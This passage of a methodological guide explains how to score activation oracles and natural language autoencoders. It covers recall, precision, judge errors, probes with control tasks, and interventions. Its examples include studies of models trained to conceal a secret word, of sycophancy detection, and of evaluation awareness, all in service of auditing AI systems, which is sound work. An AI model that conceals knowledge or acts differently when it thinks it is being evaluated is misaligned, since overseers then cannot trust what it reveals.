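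Both figures are legitimate if the experimenter also reports coverage, the share of items on which the reader gave a definite answer (80% here). Without coverage, a reader that almost never answers could look excellent. Dingeto built a monitor that checks statements in an NLA's descriptions against probes and flags a statement only if a probe contradicts it with over 90% confidence. In a test on synthetic data with an ordinary target model, every flag was correct, but the monitor caught only 27 of 733 false statements.

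Refusals and unusable outputs also need their own count. An empty string about someone the target model has never encountered shouldn't earn credit as a correct denial. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of language models as fact-checkers, a program looks for the word "true" or "false" in each verdict. If it finds neither, the researchers record a failure instead of interpreting the text by hand. They rerun some failures with the same prompt. An experimenter can do the same with a reader, provided that every item gets the same number of retries.

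### Margins of error

With 200 items, a recall of 0.60 is only a rough estimate. The simplest 95% confidence interval for a share *p* measured on *n* items is:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a recall of 0.60 ± 0.07. Precision has the same margin because the reader happened to make 200 claims. The disagreement rate is 32.5% ± 4.6 points. These margins don't account for a change in the proportion of absent items. With 1,000 absent items, the interval for precision is 0.26 to 0.34, well below the original 0.53 to 0.67.

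Two readers are easier to compare if both answer the same questions. Suppose a second reader names 20 known facts that the first one misses, and misses 8 that the first one names. The second reader's recall is 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the first. Their separate confidence intervals overlap a lot, but only the 28 facts on which the readers differ affect the comparison. The difference is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 5.

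The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which is often wrong. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested oracles on Taboo models, which conceal a secret word, using 300 combinations of prompts for each of 20 words. On Qwen3-8B, one of their methods found the word in 40% of these 6,000 cases. With *n* = 6,000, the formula gives a margin of 1.2 points. But accuracy ranged from 83% for "moon" to 12% for "rock", so the result depends heavily on which words the test includes. If each word counts as one observation, the margin is nearly ten points. The researchers therefore checked their comparisons by resampling whole words as well as individual answers. Someone who tests six attributes for each of 100 people should likewise resample whole people.

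### Readers that always answer "No"

Yes/no questions are easy to mark, but a reader may give nearly all of them the same answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles built on Qwen models often default to "No". In one of its tests, the oracle gets activations from the target model's written reasoning and has to detect whether the response is sycophantic, meaning that it tells the user what they want to hear. The original oracle of Karvonen and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but an area under the ROC curve of 0.83.

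The area under the curve uses a score for each item rather than the word the oracle writes. The score is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". A logit is the number a model computes for a possible next token before turning it into a probability. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen item whose right answer is "Yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen item whose right answer is "No". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

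Suppose two "Yes" items have scores of −1 and −2, and two "No" items have scores of −1.5 and −3. All four scores are negative, so the oracle answers "No" every time and is right on half of the items. But in three of the four pairs of a "Yes" item and a "No" item, the "Yes" item scores higher, so the area under the curve is 0.75. The oracle's internal scores therefore partly separate the two kinds of item, which its written answers don't show.

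*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes the weak sycophancy results that Jakkli and colleagues reported in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* largely to this default. But a constant preference for "No" doesn't affect the area under the curve, which they had already reported as about 0.55 to 0.60. They tested only ten prompts that revealed the user's preference and ten that didn't. If each prompt counts once, an area of 0.60 has a margin of error of roughly 0.25, so the two results may not conflict.

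Whether to correct for the default depends on what the score is for. Researchers comparing ways of training a reader want to know how much information it extracts, which the area under the curve measures. An automated monitor can also use the logits directly, with a cutoff other than zero. In the four-item example, a cutoff of −2.5 would make three answers right. But researchers have to choose the cutoff on separate items with known answers, since choosing it on the test items would inflate the score, and they should report the accuracy at that cutoff.

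None of this helps a person who types a question and reads "No". For that user, the plain denial is the reader's output, and on a known item it is a miss. The area under the curve alone doesn't measure how well the reader works for this user, so it makes sense to report accuracy on the written answers too.

The order of the options can also affect the answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, with the options in both orders, and average the logit differences. If the oracle favors "evaluation" by an amount *d* and the last option by an amount *b*, the two differences are *d* + *b* and *d* − *b*, and their average is *d*. Averaging removes the effect of order but not a general preference for the word "evaluation", which an experimenter can measure by asking the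 same question about unrelated activations.

### Splitting free text into claims

A natural language autoencoder, or an oracle answering an open question, may produce several statements at once. Suppose the reader writes that Maria Silva is "a food lover from Lisbon whose favorite dish is pizza", and the target model reliably answers "pizza" and "Japan" when asked about her. The favorite dish is then a hit, Lisbon is an unsupported claim, and "food lover" is too vague to check.

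*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) contains prompts for doing this with language models. One model lists the checkable claims in a response, each worded to make sense on its own. A second model then labels them one at a time as correct, incorrect or not verifiable. These labels measure factual accuracy, but a reader should be graded on whether its claims are true of the target model. If the target model consistently gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a reader that reports this is right about the model.

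The judge therefore needs a record of the target model's behavior. *JuryProbe* compares judges that get only a claim with judges that also get a trusted reference and decide whether the claim is fully consistent with it. The second setup suits testing an activation reader, with the target model's answers as the reference.

Some claims will be about things the experimenter never tested, such as whether Maria Silva plays the violin. Excluding them from the precision calculation is simple, but it favors readers that pad their answers with unchecked details. It is better to test the target model on a random sample of these claims, using the same paraphrasing and pass mark as for the original items. If that takes too much work, the experimenter should at least report how many claims went unchecked.

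Scoring individual claims is particularly important for NLAs, because the score they are trained on is a poor measure of whether any single claim is true. Dingeto took descriptions from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. The change noticeably worsened the reconstruction of the activation for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. He considers that figure a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. Even so, an NLA can evidently get a good reconstruction score while many details in its descriptions are wrong.

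In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M so that certain words in its input would be easy to read from its activations, and then trained an NLA on the result. About 44% of the words this NLA stated were correct, compared with 6% for an NLA trained on an ordinary copy of the model. Its recall was also higher, at 29% against 7%, so the fact that it stated fewer words can't fully explain its higher precision. The words were scored against the input text, so the experiment doesn't test stored knowledge, but it shows why precision should be reported with recall.

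### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge model also makes errors. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorts the errors of a small fact-checking model into types, and several of these types would distort a reader's score. The model sometimes accepts a claim because it shares words with the evidence, and it sometimes mishandles negation. A judge with these faults might give credit for "The model does not know that Maria Silva likes pizza" because the sentence contains "pizza". It may also reject a mostly supported answer because one part lacks explicit evidence. Larger judges probably make fewer of these mistakes, but testing a particular judge on a few planted examples of each kind will show whether it can handle them.

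Even a fairly accurate judge can inflate the scores of weak readers. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On the known items in the worked example, it would accept 114 of the reader's 120 right answers and 3 of its 30 wrong ones. Measured recall would be 117/200, or 0.59, close to the true 0.60 because the judge's two kinds of error partly cancel out. For a weaker reader with 20 right answers and 130 wrong ones, it would accept 19 and 13, so measured recall would be 0.16 when true recall is 0.10.

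If the experimenter has marked a sample of answers by hand and knows both of the judge's rates, a correction is possible:

true share right = (accepted share − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10)

For the weaker reader, the judge accepted 32 of 150 answers, or 21.3%. Of the 150 answers, 20 were right, so the corrected share is 13.3%.

A second judge can reveal a model's systematic errors. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B to mark answers to several sets of questions, then has two judges from other model families re-mark some of them. A second judge is especially useful when scoring activation readers, because a judge from the same family as the target model and the reader may share their misconceptions.

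Agreement between judges doesn't help if their task is unclear. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that its researchers struggled to get a judge to tell good oracle outputs from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric. It makes sense to build the test from facts with short answers, because deciding whether "sushi" matches "pizza" is much easier than deciding whether a description of a model's reasoning is insightful.

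### Vague answers

A reader can avoid unsupported claims by never stating anything specific. If the reader in the worked example replaced all 80 of its wrong or unsupported claims with vague phrases like "traditional dishes", its precision would rise from 0.60 to 1.00. Its disagreement rate would drop from 32.5% to 12.5%, since vague phrases don't conflict with anything. Recall would stay at 0.60, and the user would learn nothing more. The improvement is partly real, because the user is no longer misled, but the experimenter should report that 20% of the outputs were vague.

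Vague answers are common. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about a model's reasoning on problems from several fields, and a judge classified 49.4% of the answers as generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of many attempts at a math problem.

Their test with incomplete puzzles shows how well a vague answer can score. When a puzzle lacked crucial information, the oracle reported that something was missing in 78% of cases. But it also did so in 59% of cases when the puzzle was complete, and it never correctly named the missing information. The 78% figure alone would have made the oracle seem to work well. A yes/no answer about whether a model knows a fact should therefore count as a weaker result than naming the fact.

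To test whether a statement is too vague, the experimenter can give a judge the reader's statement and facts about five people, including the correct one, and ask which person it describes. "Traditional dishes" would fit several people, so the judge would do little better than chance, whereas "pizza" would usually identify Maria Silva. The judge also needs the option of choosing none of the five, because a statement can be specific but wrong.

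Whether generic answers count as claims can greatly affect precision. In the tests by Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, the oracle for Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 41% of cases. All other answers counted as wrong, but 98% of them contained none of the 20 candidate words. Many were words like "secret" or "password", often copied from the question, and some were empty. Precision is 41% if all of these answers count as claims and about 97% if none do, while recall is 41% either way. The right figure for precision lies somewhere in between, because some of the answers may have been specific words outside the list.

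### AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* comes with AObench, a suite of eleven tests for oracles. The researchers chose tasks that a good oracle should be able to do and that text inversion shouldn't solve.

| Test | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers about identical tokens from different contexts |
| Hallucination | Avoid invented details that clearly don't fit the context |
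| Missing information | Notice that a puzzle lacks a key fact |
| Sycophancy | Detect answers that cater to the user |
| Taboo | Name the secret word |
| Persona | Answer questions about the system prompt |
| Exam questions | Predict which option the model would choose if stopped in the middle of its reasoning |
| Number prediction | Predict the numbers in an arithmetic problem |
| Vagueness | Describe the model's reasoning in specific, checkable terms |
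| Domain confusion | Identify the subject of the problem |
| Backtracking | Predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning |

The researchers rescale the scores to correct for chance and average them. An oracle trained with Karvonen and colleagues' recipe scored 0.244, and the researchers' own version scored 0.435. Replacing the LatentQA questions with new ones about the target model's reasoning raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest single gain. The other changes were to give the oracle activations from five neighboring layers, train it on text that the target model had written, and double the strength at which the activations enter the oracle.

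The new questions made the oracle more specific but at first lowered its hallucination score, on which higher is better. The researchers attribute this to specific claims being easier to recognize as false. Apart from this step, the hallucination score rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

None of these figures can be converted into recall or precision. AObench doesn't sort facts into those the target model knows and those it lacks, and its hallucination score averages four tests that measure different things. A low score on one of them, number prediction, means the oracle gave wrong answers about a number the model was actually processing. A low score on another, missing information, may mean the oracle overlooked something. The average of all eleven tests is useful for ranking training methods, and the researchers report that the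 ranking was stable when they repeated the training, but a user can't work out from it how many of an oracle's claims to believe.

Scores also depend on how many activations the oracle gets. On questions about why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. It needed activations from about 20 tokens to match Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. The experimenter should fix the number of activations in advance and report it with the score.

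### Keeping only answers that repeat

A reader that samples its answers can give a different one each time, so the experimenter has to decide how to combine them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* samples four descriptions and reports both the share that contain the right word and whether any of the four does. The second score is much like the rule that accepted any of 32 Patchscopes answers. An auditor who reads all four descriptions also reads every false claim in them, so the any-of-four rule has to apply to absent items too, counting an error if any description claims one. If the reader in the worked example makes an unsupported claim 25% of the time, at least one of four independent samples will contain such a claim 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴).

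Consensus sampling keeps an answer only if most samples agree on it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* applied this to Taboo words. Without a filter, 46.6% of the oracle's answers were right. When the researchers drew ten samples for each item and kept the answer only if at least eight agreed, they retained 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the retained answers were right.

Out of 1,000 items, the oracle would name the right word on 466 without the filter. With the filter, it would give only 194 answers, of which 183 would be right, so recall on the whole set is about 18%. The filter removes nearly all of the errors but also more than half of the correct answers. That may suit an auditor who has to investigate every claim, but may not suit someone who needs to know whether a model is hiding anything at all.

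The 94.3% also comes from a test in which every target model has a secret, so it doesn't show how often ten samples would agree on a word when the model has no secret. Samples can agree because the reader has a default answer. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle which number a model was about to produce, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, whatever the problem was. A consensus filter could easily let such answers through, so the experimenter should run it on absent items too.

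### How well confidence predicts correctness

Agreement between samples is one way to assign a confidence to an oracle's answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp compared it with other methods on the Taboo models. The first version of their study, from May 2026, tested six methods on two oracles, and the current version tests five methods on four oracles. They kept agreement between samples, the probability of the answer, and asking the oracle for a confidence from 0 to 100. They moved three unusual methods to the appendix, all of which did worse than agreement. Two of these used a more elaborate sampling procedure, and the third varied the strength of the injected activation.

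The study uses two measures. The area under the ROC curve shows whether right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Expected calibration error shows whether the confidence can be read as a probability. To compute it, the researchers sort answers into ten groups by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. For example, a group with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 60% has a gap of 30 points. The error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

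| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 4–26% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 samples, temperature 1 | 22–43% | 6–18% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Number that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 56–78% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 7–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| Choice among the 20 secret words | 53–65% | 8–13% | 0.92–0.96 |

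The number that an oracle writes is useless as a measure of confidence. Of the four oracles, one wrote "100" practically every time, and another averaged 98.9% on wrong answers and 97.6% on right ones. The oracles do contain some information about their reliability, because right and wrong answers became easier to tell apart when the researchers ignored the written reply and compared the probabilities of five labels from "very low" to "very high".

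For free text, agreement among samples was the most dependable method across the four oracles, and ten samples were nearly as good as twenty. The probability of the answer word ranked answers about as well and needed only one generation, so it is a reasonable choice for sorting many answers with little compute.

The last method compares the oracle's probabilities for the 20 secret words instead of having it write an answer. Accuracy rose on every oracle and more than doubled on the two with the lowest scores. When the free-text answer named none of the 20 words, this method found the right one in 32% to 48% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Many of the free-text misses therefore came from the way the oracle produced its answer, even though it had some information about the word.

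A forced choice is therefore a good test of what a reader can extract, but it can't replace the free-text score. It requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret doesn't have. It also makes denial impossible, so the reader would make 200 unsupported claims on the 200 absent items in the worked example, unless the experimenter discards low-confidence choices.

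Any cutoff for doing so needs testing on new facts. When Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp used labeled answers to adjust the confidence scores, the results depended on how they divided the data. With a random split, the adjustment reduced the calibration error for the probability of the answer word on Qwen3-8B from 26% to about 2%. When they fitted the adjustment on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the error fell only from 17% to about 13%. Some words are much harder than others, and the adjustment partly reflected the difficulty of the particular words it was fitted on. An experimenter who sets a cutoff using questions about Maria Silva should test it on questions about other people.

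## Finding the cause when reader and behavior disagree

In the example with 400 items, the reader's output conflicts with the target model's behavior on 130: 50 denials and 30 wrong answers on known items, and 50 claims on absent items. The scores count all of these as reader errors, but the behavioral test may have put an item in the wrong set, or the activations may not have contained the fact. The cause determines what to fix, since training the reader better won't help if the fact wasn't in the activations.

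| Disagreement | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The label is wrong, and the model doesn't know the fact | New behavioral tests |
| Miss | The model knows the fact but didn't call it up on this prompt | Activations from a prompt that needs the fact |
| Miss | The fact was at another layer or token | Activations from other places |
| Miss | The fact was there, and the reader didn't report it | A second reader, a probe, an intervention |
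| Unsupported claim | The reader invented it | Ruling out the other two causes |
| Unsupported claim | The reader knows the fact from its own training | Runs without activations, or with those of a model that lacks the fact |
| Unsupported claim | The model does know the fact, and the test missed it | Broader behavioral tests |

A wrong answer on a known item needs two explanations. If the reader answers "sushi" for Maria Silva, the experimenter has to find out why it missed the correct answer, "pizza", and where "sushi" came from.

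The steps below are ordered roughly from least work to most. Retesting comes first because, if the label is wrong, all the later steps would be a search for an error the reader didn't make.

### Retesting the item

The experimenter writes new paraphrases and a new test of use, and applies the original pass mark. Repeating the old questions won't help, because under greedy decoding the model gives the same answers, including any lucky guesses.

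Suppose the model fails the retest on 20 of the 50 known items that the reader denied, and the experimenter concludes that their labels were wrong. Without them, the known set has 180 items:

recall = 120 / 180 = 0.67

Precision stays at 0.60, because a denial isn't a claim about a specific fact. Now suppose further tests show that the model does know 20 of the 50 facts that the reader claimed on absent items. Those claims become hits:

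precision = (120 + 20) / 200 = 0.70

These 20 items also join the known set. With this correction alone, recall becomes 140/220, or 0.64. With both corrections, recall and precision are each 0.70. Errors in 10% of the labels would therefore explain nearly a third of the disagreements.

But retesting only the disagreements favors the reader, because nearly every correction then raises its score. Some of the agreements may also rest on wrong labels. If the model in fact knows 15 of the 150 facts that both the reader and the behavioral test marked as unknown, those 15 become misses, and recall drops from 0.70 (140/200) to 0.65 (140/215). The experimenter should also retest a random sample of the agreements, and whoever judges the answers shouldn't know the reader's output.

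A model may fail a retest even though it has the fact. With borderline facts, it will often pass one test and fail the next, so it makes sense to leave those facts out of both sets. Retesting also repeats any fault the two tests share, so a model that hides what it knows about the user's gender on the first test will hide it on the second too.

### Activations from a prompt that needs the fact

If the label proves correct, the model may not have retrieved the fact while processing "My name is Maria Silva". The experimenter can ask the taxi question instead and record the activations just before the model answers.

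*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* compares five situations, using versions of Qwen3-8B that conceal a secret word. In four, the researchers ask the model for a hint, try to make it reveal the word, tell it to think about the word silently, or ask it something unrelated, such as arithmetic. In the fifth, they ask for a hint but supply a neutral reply themselves, such as "I understand."

An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 93% of the time when models trained to give hints were giving them. But it could have recovered the hint and guessed the word from that. The neutral reply is a useful control because its text is the same for every model and contains no clue. The oracle still did well on it, though worse with models trained to refuse.

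If a reader succeeds on the new prompt after failing on the old one, it can evidently report the fact in some circumstances, and its original denial may well have been correct about the original activations. The experimenter still needs a text-only control for the new prompt. If the reader fails again, the fact could be elsewhere in the model, or the reader could be faulty.

### Other layers and tokens

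A reader sometimes works better on activations from a layer other than the one it was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard NLA for Qwen3-8B only on activations from layer 24. But for models with six particular secret words, including "snow" and "ship", its descriptions revealed the word more reliably from activations at earlier layers. In another test, when the researchers added a concept to the model's activations at layer 12, the NLA reported it more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24.

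The best token to read also depends on the information. For the secret words, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the word far more often for activations at the start of the assistant's turn than for those anywhere else. When Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over longer stretches of text, recovery steadily fell because the average diluted the few useful activations. But when Qwen invented a result after a tool had failed, they found that activations anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal the invention. Averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the passage.

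Reading later layers can also recover some of the missing details. Dingeto examined 316 false claims by a published NLA that reads layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. For each claim, he checked whether the logit lens ranked the true value among the top 50 tokens. It did for 0.6% of the claims at layer 20 and 10.1% at layer 27, so most of the true values were still outside the top 50 at the later layer.

If a reader names the fact at one layer and not at another, the choice of layer probably caused the failure. But as with the 32 Patchscopes answers, searching many layers gives the reader extra chances to be right by luck, so the experimenter should confirm the chosen layer on new items. If the reader fails at every layer, the fact may still be present, because the reader may be unable to interpret activations from layers it wasn't trained on.

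### Probes and control tasks

When a reader's output denies a fact everywhere, one easy check is to run a second reader on the same activations. Another is to fit a probe. For home countries, the experimenter trains the probe on activations for some of the people and tests it on the others. If the probe identifies the right country well above chance, the activations contained information about the country that the reader's output left out.

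A probe also learns during its training, so its success may say little about the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this with a second task that only memorization can solve. Their probes had to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They then computed:

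selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can memorize nearly any labels. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

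The same control works for Maria Silva and the other invented people. The experimenter assigns each person a random country and trains a second probe on those labels. If the training and test data contain the same people in different prompts, this probe may do well by recognizing names, and the real probe could have done the same. If the test uses new people, memorizing names can't help, so the control should score at chance. A higher score points to a leak between the two sets.

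Random labels don't rule out every shortcut. A probe might infer a person's country from their surname, which also works for people not in the training data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar shortcut. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore train control probes on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat these controls. An experimenter can likewise shuffle countries among people whose surnames have the same origin. If the real probe still does better than the control, it is using more than the surname.

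How the data is split matters as much as the control. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, probes identified the secret word from the target models' activations with over 98% accuracy, even when the models were answering unrelated questions. But activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and the test data. The paper acknowledges that the probes may partly have recognized each model by some other trace of its training. Testing the probes on models left out of their training data would remove this doubt.

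Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is decodable, not that the target model uses it. For example, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model had output the wrong value, a probe on its final layer found the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

If the reader outputs that Maria Silva comes from Japan and a probe decodes the same fact, but no behavioral test supports it, the claim shouldn't count as a hit. The experimenter can put it in a separate group for facts that can be decoded but that the model hasn't been shown to use.

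A failed probe also proves little, because it may have had too few examples or the model may represent the fact in a form that a linear classifier can't read. In Dingeto's test on missing details, a trained probe ranked the true value in the top 50 for about 6% of the claims at layer 27, compared with 10% for the logit lens.

### When the reader has the information but doesn't report it

Dingeto's July 2026 paper separates two reasons a fact may be missing from a description. In a storage gap, the activation doesn't contain the fact. In a readout gap, the activation contains it but the reader leaves it out of the description. To measure the two gaps, he trained small language models from scratch on stories made from templates. One template describes a purchase at a market. The customer, shop and item appear before the point where he takes the activation, and the payment and outcome come after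 it. He therefore knows which details an activation could contain.

A probe decoded some details with 55% to 72% accuracy, but the NLA stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. So in at least 29 of every 100 stories, the probe would find a detail that the NLA failed to state correctly, which is a fault in the reader. The probe's failures, in 28 to 45 of every 100 stories, could mean the model hadn't stored the detail. The NLA also confidently described payments and outcomes that the model hadn't encountered yet, and these guesses were no better than chance.

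Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the reader. During the target model's training, RECAP adds linear classifiers that have to predict chosen details from the model's activations. This pushes the model to keep those details decodable. NLAs trained on the resulting story models stated the chosen details correctly nearly 100% of the time.

On Pythia-160M, RECAP made the NLA's words more accurate but left many of them wrong. After a redesign of the reader, the chosen words could be decoded from its internal state just before it began to write, with a score of about 0.80, compared with 0.03 for a matched control. Yet only 56% to 63% of the words it then wrote were correct. The information had reached the reader, but part of it was lost when the reader turned it into text.

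*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, also from July 2026, finds a more selective failure. Oracles trained on a model that conceals a certain word became worse at naming that word. The researchers fitted probes to the oracles' own activations, near the last layer, to identify which of five secret words the target model had. Chance was 20%, and the probes were right at least 90% of the time in the four situations involving the secret and 60% to 69% of the time on unrelated questions.

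These figures cover all five words, not only the one that each oracle had trouble with. But the words were equally common, so at 93% accuracy, at most about a third of the cases with any one word could be wrong. The oracle's output was very different. When the target model gave hints about "leaf", an oracle trained on the original model typically ranked "leaf" 3rd among the tokens it might output, while the oracle trained on a model that concealed "leaf" typically ranked it 8,788th.

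Like the probes on the target models, the probes on the oracles may recognize a model by other traces. A further experiment gives stronger evidence by removing the oracle's additional training from a few layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the probability of the concealed word. An oracle can't favor the right word without information about it, so the information must have been there. The failing oracles often remained confident, so a user could not have relied on low confidence as a warning.

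Bazzani and Mossing suggest tracking an NLA's scores during training to investigate why it leaves something out. On the influence of misleading hints and the age of blog authors, scores stopped improving early and changes to the NLA didn't help, so the activations may contain little more to report. On math techniques and historical periods, scores rose and then fell while reconstruction kept improving, so training may have replaced this information with details more useful for reconstruction. Scores on secret words kept rising for most of training, which suggests that the NLA was still learning to report them. These patterns don't prove the explanations, but each suggests a different remedy.

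### Intervening on the activation

To find out whether the model uses what a probe has found, the experimenter has to change the activation and measure the effect on the model's behavior. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two common ways to do this. One is to remove a component's contribution, for example by replacing it with an average over many inputs. The other is to swap in an activation from a different run.

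Swapping is especially informative for a single fact because the experimenter can predict the specific new answer. Of the two copies described earlier, the first was trained on Japan as Maria Silva's home country and the second on Norway. The experimenter asks the first copy the taxi question but replaces its activation at "Silva" with the second copy's. If the answer changes from yen to kroner, the swapped-in activation contained information about her country that the first copy used.

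Removing information requires more care, since any damage to an activation can change an answer. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control from earlier work that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If removing random directions changes the answers just as often, the effect is not specific to the fact.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control to test a probe that reads whether statements are true. They instructed the target model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then split its activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how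 strongly they affected the model's choice between the two answers. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists.

They then removed equally large groups of features and counted how often the answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| On both lists | 13–27% |
| Important only to the probe | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Much of what the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answers. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the answers shifted the answers mostly in one direction. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model always gave a valid "True" or "False", so the changes don't come from a general breakdown. But an effect on behavior doesn't show that the intervention altered only the intended information, so the experimenter should also check the direction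 of the change.

In a more extreme case from Dingeto, the details that RECAP made decodable had almost no effect on behavior when he changed the activation. This doesn't prove that the model never uses the information, since it may use a copy at another token or look up the fact again at a later layer. A change in behavior would be much more informative, but it would only apply to that prompt and that place in the model.

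After these steps, the experimenter might sort the reader's 50 denials on known items like this:

| Finding | Denials | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails the retest | 20 | Remove from the known set |
| The reader names the fact while the model is using it | 12 | Miss, probably due to the prompt |
| The reader names the fact at another layer or token | 6 | Miss, probably due to the location |
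| A probe finds the fact, but the reader never names it | 7 | Miss, probably due to the reader |
| Nothing finds the fact | 5 | Miss, cause unknown |

Only the first row changes recall, which becomes 0.67. Counting the next 18 denials as hits would raise it to 138/180, or 0.77, but the reader had several extra attempts at those items. If the new prompts and layers seem better, the experimenter should use them in a new test with new items. An intervention on the seven items in the fourth row can strengthen the evidence against the reader by showing that the model was using the facts at that moment.

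### Tracing an unsupported claim

When the reader makes a claim about an absent item, the experimenter again checks behavior first, repeating the generous screen for absent facts with new questions. If the model still shows no knowledge of the claimed fact, the experimenter does the control runs, giving the reader either no activations or those of a model that lacks the fact. If the reader makes the same claim each time, the claim probably comes from its own training or a default answer. If it makes the claim only with the original activations, they contribute something, but perhaps only an association with the name.

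Comparing a reader's claims with the input text is not enough to show that the reader invented them, because other explanations have to be ruled out first. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a judge model check the descriptions from four published NLAs against the text. More than 75% of the claims from each NLA contradicted the text or had no support in it. Some were plainly invented. For example, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and one description gave three other names. However, the judge had only the text, so it would also count a correct report of something the model knew or inferred as unsupported.

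False claims from an NLA can also carry information about the activation. In one of Dingeto's stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description placed her at a market with a mirror, and changing "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction worse. The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently learned a private code in which the wrong words helped identify the activation. When Dingeto tested this with a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Such a false claim comes from the activation, but it misleads anyone who reads it as English, so it should count as unsupported.

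Dingeto's audit of the published Qwen2.5-7B NLA also changes one claim at a time. It scores reconstructions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reconstructions from the original descriptions average 0.84. Changing a specific claim lowers the score by more than 0.05 for 2.1% of these claims, by more than 0.02 for 4.2%, and by more than 0.10 for 1.6%.

He calls these figures a lower bound because, in a control test, the reconstruction score detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it detected specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% (2.1/0.28), which is still small. He gives more weight to a comparison in which probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the general topic with about 18%, after correcting for chance. Changes to the description's wording gave results that fit this too. Paraphrasing it preserved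 89% of the reconstruction score, whereas masking the content words left only 4%.

Dingeto concludes that the activation lacked most of the specific facts, so this NLA's main problem is a storage gap, unlike the readout gap in the market stories. Better training could stop the reader from inventing such details, but could not make it report them correctly from that activation. The 2% also does not measure how many claims are true. In the story about Mia, the NLA got her name right, yet changing the name barely affected the reconstruction.

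## Disagreement rates in published tests

None of the tests described so far uses a single set of facts, sorted by the target model's behavior, to report both how often a reader denies facts the model knows and how often the reader makes claims about facts the model doesn't know.

Two tests come close. Li and colleagues tested one reader on invented people whom only the target model knew, and a different reader on people whom only the reader knew. The two results can't be combined into one score because the readers differed. Jakkli and colleagues used a single oracle on both complete and incomplete puzzles. With equal numbers of each, only 57% of its reports of missing information would be correct. But they scored the oracle against the puzzles' text, so if Qwen3 hadn't noticed that anything was missing, an oracle that reported nothing missing would be marked wrong even though it was right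 about Qwen3.

### Invented claims in NLA descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied invented claims in descriptions from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran the NLA on ordinary text, such as a passage on Korean historical records. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, listed the checkable claims in each description and judged how specific each claim was and whether the text supported it.

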